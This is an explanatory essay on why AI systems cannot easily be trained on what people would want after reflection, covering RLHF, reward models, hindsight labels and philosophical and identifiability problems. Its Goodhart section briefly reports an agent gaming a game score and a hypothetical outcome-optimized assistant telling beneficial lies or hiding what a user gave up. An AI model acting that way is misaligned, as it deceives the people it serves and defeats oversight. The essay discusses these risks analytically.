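# Training and testing AI on what people would want after reflection, when nobody can observe it

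## What the missing training label is

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A person reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies like it. Some researchers want a more demanding target: what people would want if they knew more and had time to think. Nobody can observe that preference, so there are no examples of it to train on and no correct answers to test against.

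A woman asks an assistant whether she should leave her job and move to another city to live with her partner. The assistant tells her to go. That evening she gives the advice five stars because it was kind and clear and agreed with what she was already inclined to do. A year later she would give it two. She and her partner are still together, but she has found no comparable work and misses her old colleagues more than she expected. She will never give a third rating, the one she would choose if she knew every relevant fact, including how the year would have gone had she stayed, and had thought about it until her opinion settled.

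The rating a year later uses more information than the rating that evening, but it can still differ from the fully informed verdict. She has experienced only one of the two options. A sound decision may have turned out badly through bad luck (for example, the firm that promised her an interview went bankrupt), or she may have got used to a narrower life and stopped minding.

Idealized preferences are what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information, clear reasoning and enough time to reflect. In machine learning, a label is the judgment attached to a training example, such as "response A is better than response B". A rater is the person or model that supplies the label. Ground truth is the correct answer used to score a prediction or behaviour. When raters label photographs of cats, the labels nearly always match the ground truth. For advice about the move, a developer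 can collect as many labels as it can pay for and still have no ground truth about what the person would want under those improved conditions.

### Who proposed the target

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the idea its best-known form in AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there. Giving him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, where the diamond is. He extends this to humankind, arguing that a powerful AI should start from what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Coherent" adds the condition that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. That condition does not apply to one woman's question about a move, which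 requires only extrapolation.

He also saw the measurement problem. People have no "little display" in the back of the neck that shows their volition, so some procedure has to compute it from what is known about them. A procedure can be called a volition extrapolator without being one. His example is a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. That one is obviously wrong, but without ground truth it is much harder to tell a good extrapolator from a subtly wrong one.

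The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry reports that Yudkowsky considered the plan obsolete almost immediately, because the essay had conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. The definition is still a common point of reference.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists several things an AI system might serve: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Revealed preferences are inferred from behaviour, such as the evenings the woman has spent looking at flats near her partner. Informed preferences, Gabriel's version of idealized preferences, are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. He cautions that somebody must choose a corrective filter to get from observed preferences to informed ones, and the data don't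 determine that choice. He adds that someone with full information who reasons well about how to achieve their ends could still want to harm themselves or other people, so the target would still need outside limits. Philosophers also dispute whether there is a single answer to what someone would want on reflection.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing alignment work as relying heavily on preferences inferred from users' choices and clicks, even though these preferences may be misinformed, or adaptive, meaning that people have limited what they want to fit their circumstances.

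The most recent proposal of this family comes from Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper that argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their approval in the moment. Like Yudkowsky, they favor an idealized target, but they reject his version because its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, and somebody would have to solve the whole extrapolation problem first. They instead propose a floor of competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that evaluators can check each of these today against something outside anyone's opinion. In the woman's case, an evaluator can check what the assistant told her about rents and vacancies. But no benchmark fixes how much a career should weigh against living with a partner, and Kazeev and Phan leave such choices to the person's own values, so the hardest part of her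 question still has no label.

### How comparisons become a training signal

The standard way to train on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any human can score. The team therefore showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model then scored everything the humans never saw. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

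*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for training language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score replies the language model generates, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed this recipe. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

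The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Suppose reply A warmly tells the woman to go and scores 3, while reply B asks what she would do if she found no work there and scores 1. The difference is 2, so the formula gives 1/(1+exp(-2)), or about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute amount of value. It advises judging the model by its accuracy on comparisons it was not trained on, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

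For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When A's score is 2 higher than B's, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks B, the loss is 2.13, and training shrinks the gap between the scores. When 88 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 88/12, or about 2.

If the same hundred people would choose B by 80 to 20 after thinking about the question for a week, the right difference for their considered judgment would be about -1.4. There is no sign of this in the evening's data, and adding a thousand more evening raters would only make the estimate of 2 more precise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes this point in its definition, where the reward model approximates human preferences and the ground-truth reward is unobserved.

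The model allows only for random error. Bradley-Terry treats a rater's choice as a noisy reading of an underlying score, and Christiano and colleagues added an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps the prediction at 0.95, however large the gap in scores. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but the fitting procedure treats a mistake that most raters share as part of the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives a likely example: a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

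Two other features of the data widen the gap. First, as Lambert points out, the chosen reply is often only the better of those shown, so a rater can prefer one piece of bad advice to another. Second, the rater is often not the person with the problem. InstructGPT's contractors judged replies to prompts that mostly came from other people, tried to infer what the writer had meant, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the woman's case, that label would record a stranger's quick guess at what she wanted. The InstructGPT paper says that the model was aligned to inferred intention for simplicity, and it lists ideal preferences among the alternatives that need more research.

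RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer stage that uses verifiable rewards, which suits work such as mathematics, where developers can check the final answer. Better checkers do not help with training on what people would want after reflection, because there is no final answer to check.

### Three kinds of missing label

A label can be missing because it is expensive to collect, because it doesn't exist yet, or because nothing that could happen would ever produce it.

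The woman's verdict after a week of deliberation could be collected, but it would take far longer than a typical RLHF label. She could visit the city, ring some employers and talk to her partner about money before she rated the advice. Yudkowsky's illustration of thinking faster is similar: someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a much simpler way after an extra week of thought. A forty-hour week is about 36,000 times as long as the four seconds or so that a contractor spent on a pair of clips. InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts, and spending a week on each would take 1.3 million hours, or roughly 660 people working for a year. Three hundred such labels would take one person about six years, and a large laboratory could afford that much work. That is too few labels for RLHF as usually practised, but it may be enough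 for a test.

Her verdict a year later is a hindsight label, a judgment collected after the consequences of an interaction are known or have been simulated. Without simulation, the developer can't get the label sooner by spending more money. It must wait and then find her again, and by then it may have replaced the model that gave the advice. The label also covers only the course of action she chose. Training methods that use hindsight have to deal with each of these difficulties.

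Nobody can ever collect the verdict the woman would give if she were fully informed. She would need to know how both moving and staying would turn out, and she can only do one. The other obstacle is the distance between her and the person she would be after all that reflection. Yudkowsky grades this distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody told her. For example, if her partner is about to accept a post in her own city, a developer can get the label by telling her so in one sentence and asking again. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument. At long distance, she could not understand the wish, so explaining it and asking whether she agrees would test nothing. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not go beyond the short distance, because people are too unreliable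 at extrapolating and too ready to interfere for other people's own good.

Researchers can measure how much evening ratings differ from ratings given after a week or a year, but not how far any of these ratings are from the fully informed verdict. Even if a study shows that people's judgments change a lot over a week of thought and then stop changing, it takes a further argument to conclude that the settled judgments match that verdict.

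### Goodhart's law

Every label a developer can collect is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. An imperfect proxy does limited harm in a survey but can do more in training, which searches for whatever scores best. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy that is optimized hard tends to stop tracking what it stood for. Gabriel describes a boat-racing game in which an agent trained to maximize its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the behavior that scores best on it can be disastrous by the true objective.

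The same thing can happen more slowly with advice. Suppose evening raters give credit for both useful content and agreement. As long as there is useful content to add, training teaches the model to add it, and both the rating and the woman's eventual verdict improve. After that, the model can gain more credit only by agreeing with her more firmly, so the rating keeps rising while the advice gets worse.

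InstructGPT's training reduced the reward by a penalty that grew as the model became more likely to give replies that its starting version would rarely have given. The penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting version to increase the reward, but it adds no information about where the reward is wrong.

Training on labels collected later changes which shortcuts earn a high score. Kazeev and Phan, who want systems judged by outcomes, concede that a system optimized for outcomes could learn to tell beneficial lies, since inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients stick to it. An assistant scored on the woman's contentment after a year might learn to hide from her what she had given up. Kazeev and Phan respond by making honesty a constraint that no improvement in outcomes can override.

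Christiano and colleagues could often check whether a reward model had gone astray. Many of their games and robot tasks had a built-in score, which they hid from the agent and used to evaluate the behaviour that the reward model produced. A backflip had no such score, so people had to watch the result and judge it. Advice about the move has no such score either, and human judgment is a weaker check on it, because a new panel of evening raters would probably share the blind spots of the panel whose labels trained the model.

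## Whether there is one answer to what a person would want on reflection

A label can be missing because it is hidden or because it does not exist. The number of coins in a locked box is hidden, and somebody can be right about it without opening the box. But when rain cancels a football match, there may be no particular score that the match would have had, even if one team was stronger.

The woman's fully informed verdict on moving to her partner's city may be hidden, or it may not exist. If it is hidden, a developer can get closer to it by collecting better proxies, though nobody can measure how close. If it does not exist, a system trained to predict it will reproduce whatever its developers chose when they defined it. Philosophers trying to say what makes something good for a person have argued for decades over whether such verdicts exist.

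### What to ask the ideal self

On a full-information account, what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this view is appealing partly because it is easy to see why a person would care about her own good if it depends on something in her.

The usual reference is Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986). Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines her with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of her psychology, her circumstances and the laws of nature. He calls this idealized person A+. In the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for herself.

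The difference matters in ordinary cases. Suppose the woman is thinking of spending a week in the new city before she decides. Her fully informed self has no use for the trip, because she already knows what the city is like and who is hiring. But she would want the actual woman, who knows neither, to go. Using the fully informed self's own wants as the guide would commit the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would be true under changed conditions when the change removes what mattered, in this case the woman's ignorance.

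Michael Smith made the same distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says we should think of the ideal counterpart as an advisor to listen to rather than an exemplar to copy. A developer should therefore ask someone who has studied a decision for a month what she would want her earlier self to do, which may differ from what she wants now.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that my ideal self, as my advisor, cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. A desire is rational for me only if there is some way I could rationally acquire it, so the advice can only draw on information that the ideal self could reliably convey to me. If Shemmer is right, Yudkowsky's long-distance wishes, which the woman could not understand however patiently somebody explained them, are not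 part of the target. The remaining wishes are easier to test, because a developer could in principle tell her the information and ask again.

Railton's account allows each person a different answer, but Smith (1994) held that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) lists Smith's conditions for being fully rational: having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, deliberating correctly, being free from depression and similar states, and caring that one's desires fit together.

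Smith could allow for differences in taste. A beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit the wine bar. Sobel's objection is about ideals, which people hold whatever their tastes are. Someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. For full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals, including personal ones such as dressing fashionably. Sobel sees no good argument that they would, or that a person's considered desires give her reasons only if everyone else shares them. Smith now thinks his 1994 approach leads to a "dead end".

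The woman's question about the move can have a single label as long as the various people she might become through reflection would agree with one another, even if strangers would disagree with her. Several arguments cast doubt on that agreement too.

### Whether one mind could judge every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable". One central line of his argument runs roughly like this:

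1. To rank two lives, the ideal self must know what each is like for the person living it.
2. What some lives are like depends on the person's not knowing about the alternatives.
3. The ideal self knows about all the alternatives.
4. So there are lives she cannot know in the way that ranking them requires.

Someone who has never thought of leaving her home town may be content in a way that a person who remembers forty other lives cannot be. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limits the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A defender of the account can suppose that the ideal self lives each life in turn, forgets it, and recovers all the memories at the end. But she would then remember judging the lives differently from inside each one, and would still need a way to weigh those judgments against each other.

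Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes two arguments, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. In the first, Rosati grants that the ideal self, or Ideal Advisor, is possible. But something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, and the Advisor needs emotional capacities that the person may lack to understand all her options. Suppose she freely tells her friends their faults. The Advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, but if she lacks that empathy, she may be unmoved by what the Advisor wants for her.

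Rosati then argues that the idea of the Advisor is incoherent. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An Advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

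Norlin replies that this shows only that such an Advisor is very hard to imagine. He also points out that both arguments target accounts on which the Advisor knows everything there is to know. If "full information" meant everything the woman herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends the stronger account against the related complaint that it ties a person to her current motives and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. He counts her personal ideals among those motives.

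Norlin's weaker version suits a developer better because it is closer to something people could do. The arguments about incompatible characters are also less convincing for a choice of flat than for a choice that shapes the next twenty years. But what the woman is capable of knowing depends on how long she has, who helps her and what she reads first, so a developer using the weaker version has more to specify.

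### When the choice changes the judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences, such as having a first child, that a person cannot imagine accurately beforehand and that change what she cares about. If she wants to choose by what the outcome will be like for her, she has to know how she will value it. She can't know that until she has had the experience, and by then she is judging it with preferences the experience gave her. Full information would remove her ignorance but would not settle whether the choice should follow her earlier or later preferences.

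Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone considering marriage who knows that he would rather be single if he married, and would rather be married if he stayed single. The woman could be in the same position, wishing she had stayed if she moves and wishing she had moved if she stays. If a developer could collect hindsight labels from both futures, each choice would be labelled wrong. If she would instead be glad of whichever choice she made, both labels would be favourable. In either case, the labels would not rank the choices, because the developer would still lack a standard for comparing the two futures.

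### Choosing how to idealize

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Brandt that is close to the woman's. A Harvard professor has a job offer from Los Angeles. He would already prefer to take it if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appall him. Brandt recommends asking what he would prefer after "cognitive psychotherapy", which means confronting his desires repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts. This might well extinguish his aversion to leaving.

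It is not clear whether the treatment would have corrected a mistake or destroyed something he valued. He could know every fact about both universities and still be attached to one of them. Someone who thinks loyalty to a place is part of a good life will want a procedure that preserves it, while someone who thinks it is mere habit will want one that removes it. Gabriel's warning that somebody must choose a corrective filter applies here, because several procedures can supply all the facts and avoid errors of logic yet settle conflicts between desires differently. On these accounts a procedure's output is what makes an answer right, so there is no independent right answer to check the outputs against, and choosing a procedure is a value judgment.

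Letting the person choose the procedure only partly solves the problem. The professor may be as undecided about how to reflect as he is about Los Angeles, or he may favour a method that would stop him learning things he ought to know. Letting his idealized self choose is circular, because someone must first decide which idealized self to use. It is also not enough that the person who comes out of a procedure approves of it, since the same would be true of successful brainwashing.

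The order of arguments can also matter within a single procedure. Suppose the woman starts with no leaning. She will hear one argument for moving (years apart from her partner are hard to make up later) and one for staying (she would depend on his income and might never get back into her field). Each argument has a strength of 4, and leanings toward moving are positive. She counts an argument at full strength, or at half strength if it goes against her current leaning.

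| Order | After one argument | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, then income | +4 | +4 − 2 = +2 | Move |
| Income, then partner | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 | Stay |

She has heard the same two arguments either way. A defender of idealized preferences will say that an ideal reasoner wouldn't have the bias of halving the strength of unwelcome arguments. With both arguments at full strength, either order gives zero. If the income argument had a strength of 5, either order would give −1 and she would stay. So this example shows only that the result of a flawed procedure can depend on the order of the arguments.

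A case in which the first argument changes what she counts as a good reason is harder to dismiss. Suppose the argument about her partner convinces her that couples should judge a move by what is best for the two of them together. If she had heard the argument about income first, it would have convinced her that nobody should give up the means to support themselves. These principles conflict in her situation, and whichever she accepts first gives her grounds to reject the other. Hearing both arguments again will not change her view. She could hold both principles tentatively until she had heard everything, but then she would need a way to weigh them, and different reasonable ways could give different verdicts.

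A researcher who followed her through either order alone would see her opinion change and then remain stable. To detect the problem, the researcher would also have to run the other order on people as similar to her as possible. Only experiments can show how often real deliberation works like this.

### Options that are neither better nor equal

Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options on a par. One step in her argument uses a small improvement to show that two options are not equally good. Suppose that after all her reflection the woman finds neither moving nor staying better, and her partner then offers £500 toward the cost of the move. Moving with the £500 is clearly better than moving without it, but it may still be no better than staying. If so, moving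 and staying were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good options would make it better than the other.

An opponent can say that one option was better all along and the woman failed to see which. Her label would then exist but be hidden, whereas if Chang is right, there is no label that picks one option over the other. The £500 does not settle the dispute, because someone who is very unsure which of two options is better will stay unsure after a small improvement to one of them. Chang also needs a further argument to show that the options are on a par rather than impossible to compare.

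A standard reward model cannot represent her position. It gives each option a single score, so it can record that neither is better only by giving them equal scores. If moving and staying both score 0 and the £500 adds 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1/(1+exp(-0.5)), or about 0.62, that she would choose moving with the £500 over staying, even though her considered view was that it is no better than staying.

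### What the label could contain

One reply to these difficulties is to keep only the judgments that survive across many reasonable idealizations. Suppose one procedure preserves the woman's attachment to her work and another lets it fade, with these scores:

| Option | Attachment preserved | Attachment fades |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Move with £500 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay | 3.0 | 1.0 |

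Both procedures rank moving with the £500 above moving without it, so the comparison between those two options gets a single label. The procedures disagree about where staying ranks, so a developer who follows this reply excludes comparisons involving staying from the training data.

How well this works depends on which procedures the developer admits. No labels survive if it admits strange enough procedures, and almost all survive if it admits only those that fit its own outlook. Still, it is easier to agree on ruling out hypnosis than on a single best way to reflect. The surviving labels may also be limited to fairly obvious judgements. Any reasonable idealization would favour a reply that gives the woman the true number of vacancies over one that invents a job for her, but Kazeev and Phan's floor of accuracy and honesty already covers that.

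Another reply treats the disagreement as part of the correct answer. The woman's options then form a partial ordering, in which only some pairs are ranked, and the label can be a set of acceptable answers. For the three options in the table, the set would contain staying and moving with the £500, since moving without the money is worse than moving with it. A model could be trained on this label with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the total probability it gives to the set. If it gives 0.5 to staying, 0.3 to moving with the £500 and 0.2 to moving without it, the loss is -log(0.8), or about 0.22. Training would reduce the 0.2 without favouring either of the other two options.

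When the choice is only between staying and the improved move, the set contains both options, so their probabilities add up to 1 and the loss is always zero. Training on this comparison therefore has the same effect as leaving it out. The comparison is more useful in testing, because an evaluator can mark a system down for telling the woman that one option is clearly right. Giving half the labels to each option would instead push their scores together, as though they were equal, and bring back the problem with the £500.

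Some philosophers go further and say that reflection creates the answer. In "Hard Choices" (2017), Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one of them by committing herself to it. On this view, there is no label to collect until the woman commits herself. A simulation of her deliberating would show one commitment she might have made, but her actual commitment wouldn't be wrong for differing from it. Once she has decided to stay, there is a single answer to what she should do next, but that doesn't mean last month's advice to move was wrong. A developer could still train the assistant to give her accurate information and leave the decision to her.

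This reply applies only to choices where neither option is better to begin with. If the woman commits herself to moving because somebody lied to her about a job, her commitment does not make moving the right answer. A developer would need some other way to find out which choices the reply covers.

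## What choices alone can reveal about values

If the question of what someone would want on reflection has an answer, a developer might hope to infer it from what that person does. Records of behaviour are much easier to obtain than a week of deliberation, and shops, video sites and AI assistants already keep many of them.

Suppose an office worker passes a table of sweets and fruit every afternoon and takes sweets 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a difference in value of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. An assistant that took this as his preference would order sweets for him.

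But he might prefer fruit on reflection, with a difference of -1, and feel a temptation worth 2.386 whenever the sweets are in front of him. The two values add up to 1.386, so he again takes sweets 80% of the time. An assistant that served the preference he has on reflection would order fruit.

Watching him for longer does not settle which explanation is right. Any sequence of choices is equally probable under both explanations, so a developer who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so after 10,000 afternoons. The total is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data on his choices would single out one value for it, but the considered preference is not.

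There may also be no fixed difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person with competing values, such as health and pleasure, who has no settled rate for trading one against the other. Each time she is forced to choose, she weighs them a little differently, so an observer thinks she has one preference and makes random errors. If the office worker is like this, the 1.386 reflects how often pleasure happens to get the greater weight.

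### Rewards and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the difficulty of this inference is. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person values, and a planner, which is everything that turns those values into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

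For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. To see what this allows, suppose the office worker always takes sweets. Each of these explanations fits:

| Planner | How he chooses | What he values |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Takes whatever he values most | Sweets 1, fruit 0 |
| Anti-rational | Takes whatever he values least | Sweets -1, fruit 0 |
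| Indifferent | Takes sweets regardless of his values | Nothing |
| Tempted | Pursues his values but gives in to sweets within reach | Fruit above sweets |

The same choices imply opposite shopping lists depending on whether we assume the person is a perfect planner or an anti-rational one. This is also true when choices are noisy. Someone who takes sweets 80% of the time could value sweets more by 1.386 and tend to pick what he values more, or value fruit more by 1.386 and tend to pick what he values less.

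Acting cautiously can't guarantee an assistant low regret, either, where regret is the value lost compared with the best available course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible. Observation cannot rule out that reward, because every reward fits the observed behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not pick the intended explanation

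Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits a person's choices doesn't help rule out the anti-rational planner, even though that planner looks absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward.

If a planner and reward fit a person's behaviour, a computer can reproduce that behaviour by running the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The perfect, anti-rational and indifferent pairs come close to this limit. For example, once a programmer has a program for everything the office worker does, it takes only a few more lines to add that the worker values whatever he does.

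The intended explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how strong his temptation is, when it operates and how it varies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to give its exact size and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

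Even a developer who found the intended reward and planner could not use simplicity to rule out the opposite pair. Putting a minus sign in front of both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

The results about the three degenerate pairs and the minus signs follow from the definitions, provided that the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, but they support this with evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person over time. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not make simplicity enough to identify the intended pair.

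When two scientific theories will always make the same predictions, it rarely matters which one we use. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the Occam's razor paper, points out that the choice does matter for theories of someone's preferences. Two accounts of what the office worker wants can make the same predictions about everything he will ever do and still give different answers about what to buy him.

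People still infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Inference is therefore still worth attempting, but their result means that a developer has to defend those assumptions on grounds other than fit to the data.

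How someone reaches a decision may provide further evidence of what they value. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. She calls either way, so her action doesn't show which she wants. An observer who could inspect her reasoning and interpret it correctly might be able to tell.

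### What unlimited data would leave open

Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work that trained reward models on pairs of clips, makes a related argument with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it wide open.

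A model that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system also needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't show whether an error model is right, because models with opposite accounts of the mistakes can make the same predictions. He thinks a simple error model is good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city.

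His table would be very useful to anyone interested in idealized preferences, because it would include every label that takes too long to collect. It would contain what the woman would say about moving after a week of inquiries, after hearing the arguments in either order, and after a month with a skilled manipulator. But nothing in the table would distinguish good reflection from manipulation, so the developer would still have to choose which entries to trust.

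### When ambiguity is harmless

Even when a developer knows exactly how a person's values lead to choices, some ambiguity about those values remains. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains for several common kinds of data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data rule out some rewards but leave more than one. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, doubling every number in a reward never changes which option is best.

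Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If the office worker takes sweets 80% of the time, a developer who knows the form of the noise can calculate how strongly he prefers them. If he never errs and always takes sweets, his choices show only that he prefers them. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. The office worker's temptation breaks that assumption, so the calculation can misstate his values.

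Ambiguity about a person's values can be harmless at first but become serious when circumstances change. Suppose a shop sells a mystery bag that is equally likely to contain sweets or fruit, and a customer buys it whenever it costs less than 5. She may value sweets at 10 and fruit at 0, or the other way round, since the bag is worth 5 on average in both cases. If the shop then starts putting sweets in 90% of the bags and fruit in the rest, a bag is worth either 9 or 1 to her on average, and her old purchases don't show which.

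Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a reward is learned from a person's actions, and value can depend on how an action turns out, the learned reward can be almost anything for actions whose consequences have changed. The customer could resolve the ambiguity by comparing sweets with fruit directly, which is one advantage of asking for comparisons over watching behaviour. An assistant that finds people new options changes what their actions lead to, so it is likely to face this problem often.

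### Outcomes nobody has chosen between

People also care about many things they have never had to make a choice about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so no record of his behaviour shows this preference. He calls this the value generalization problem. A system that has interpreted every past action correctly must still predict values for outcomes outside the record.

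Correlations across many people work for recommending music but offer little help with highly personal situations or events that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values instead. For example, someone who values health will probably not want a scorpion near the bed. In his formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its value for its own sake plus the difference they believe it makes to other things they value.

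Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would reduce her chance of flu from 20% to 5%, and that having flu is worth -10 to her. The vaccine is then worth 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, even if she has never considered having one. If she wrongly believes that it does nothing, it is worth 0 to her. A developer could simply calculate her informed preference, which she has never expressed, by replacing the false belief with the true one, which gives 1.5.

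De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should make that replacement. His example is someone who smokes only because he falsely believes it is almost harmless. The method also requires knowing which values are basic. Miriam may get vaccinated because she dislikes flu or because her employer expects it, and working out which brings back the problem of inferring values from behaviour. The method also holds basic values fixed, so it cannot determine what Brandt's professor should want if reflection would change his attachment to Harvard.

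### Assuming a particular bias

One way to infer people's values from their choices is to assume in advance how people go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several models that do this. Some allow for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to what they can have soon, and others for attitudes to risk. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) assumes that people plan a limited way ahead and revise as they go, which lets a system infer a goal from a failed attempt to reach it.

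Suppose a developer assumes that temptation affects only sweets within reach. The developer can then ask the office worker to order snacks a week ahead. If he chooses sweets 27% of the time, the value of sweets minus the value of fruit is the natural logarithm of 0.27/0.73, or about -1. The temptation at the table must then be about 2.386, and the assistant should order fruit.

The conclusion depended on the developer's assumption. Another developer with the same data could say that people ordering ahead want to seem healthy, or forget how tired they will be by four o'clock, and that the choice at the table is the better guide.

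Skalse and Abate argue that no model of behaviour will ever be completely right, so what matters is how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the inferred values. They derive the conditions under which standard models still give correct conclusions. They also cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. Experimenters can measure these errors only when they already know the reward.

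*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It assumes that people have true preferences, which their ratings may obscure when a cognitive bias is likely, and it varies how rational the training method assumes the rater is. Giving doubtful labels less weight can limit the effect of biased ratings. But as long as the method assumes that raters tend to choose what they value more, it can discount a rater's choice of sweets over fruit but can't treat that choice as evidence that the rater values fruit more.

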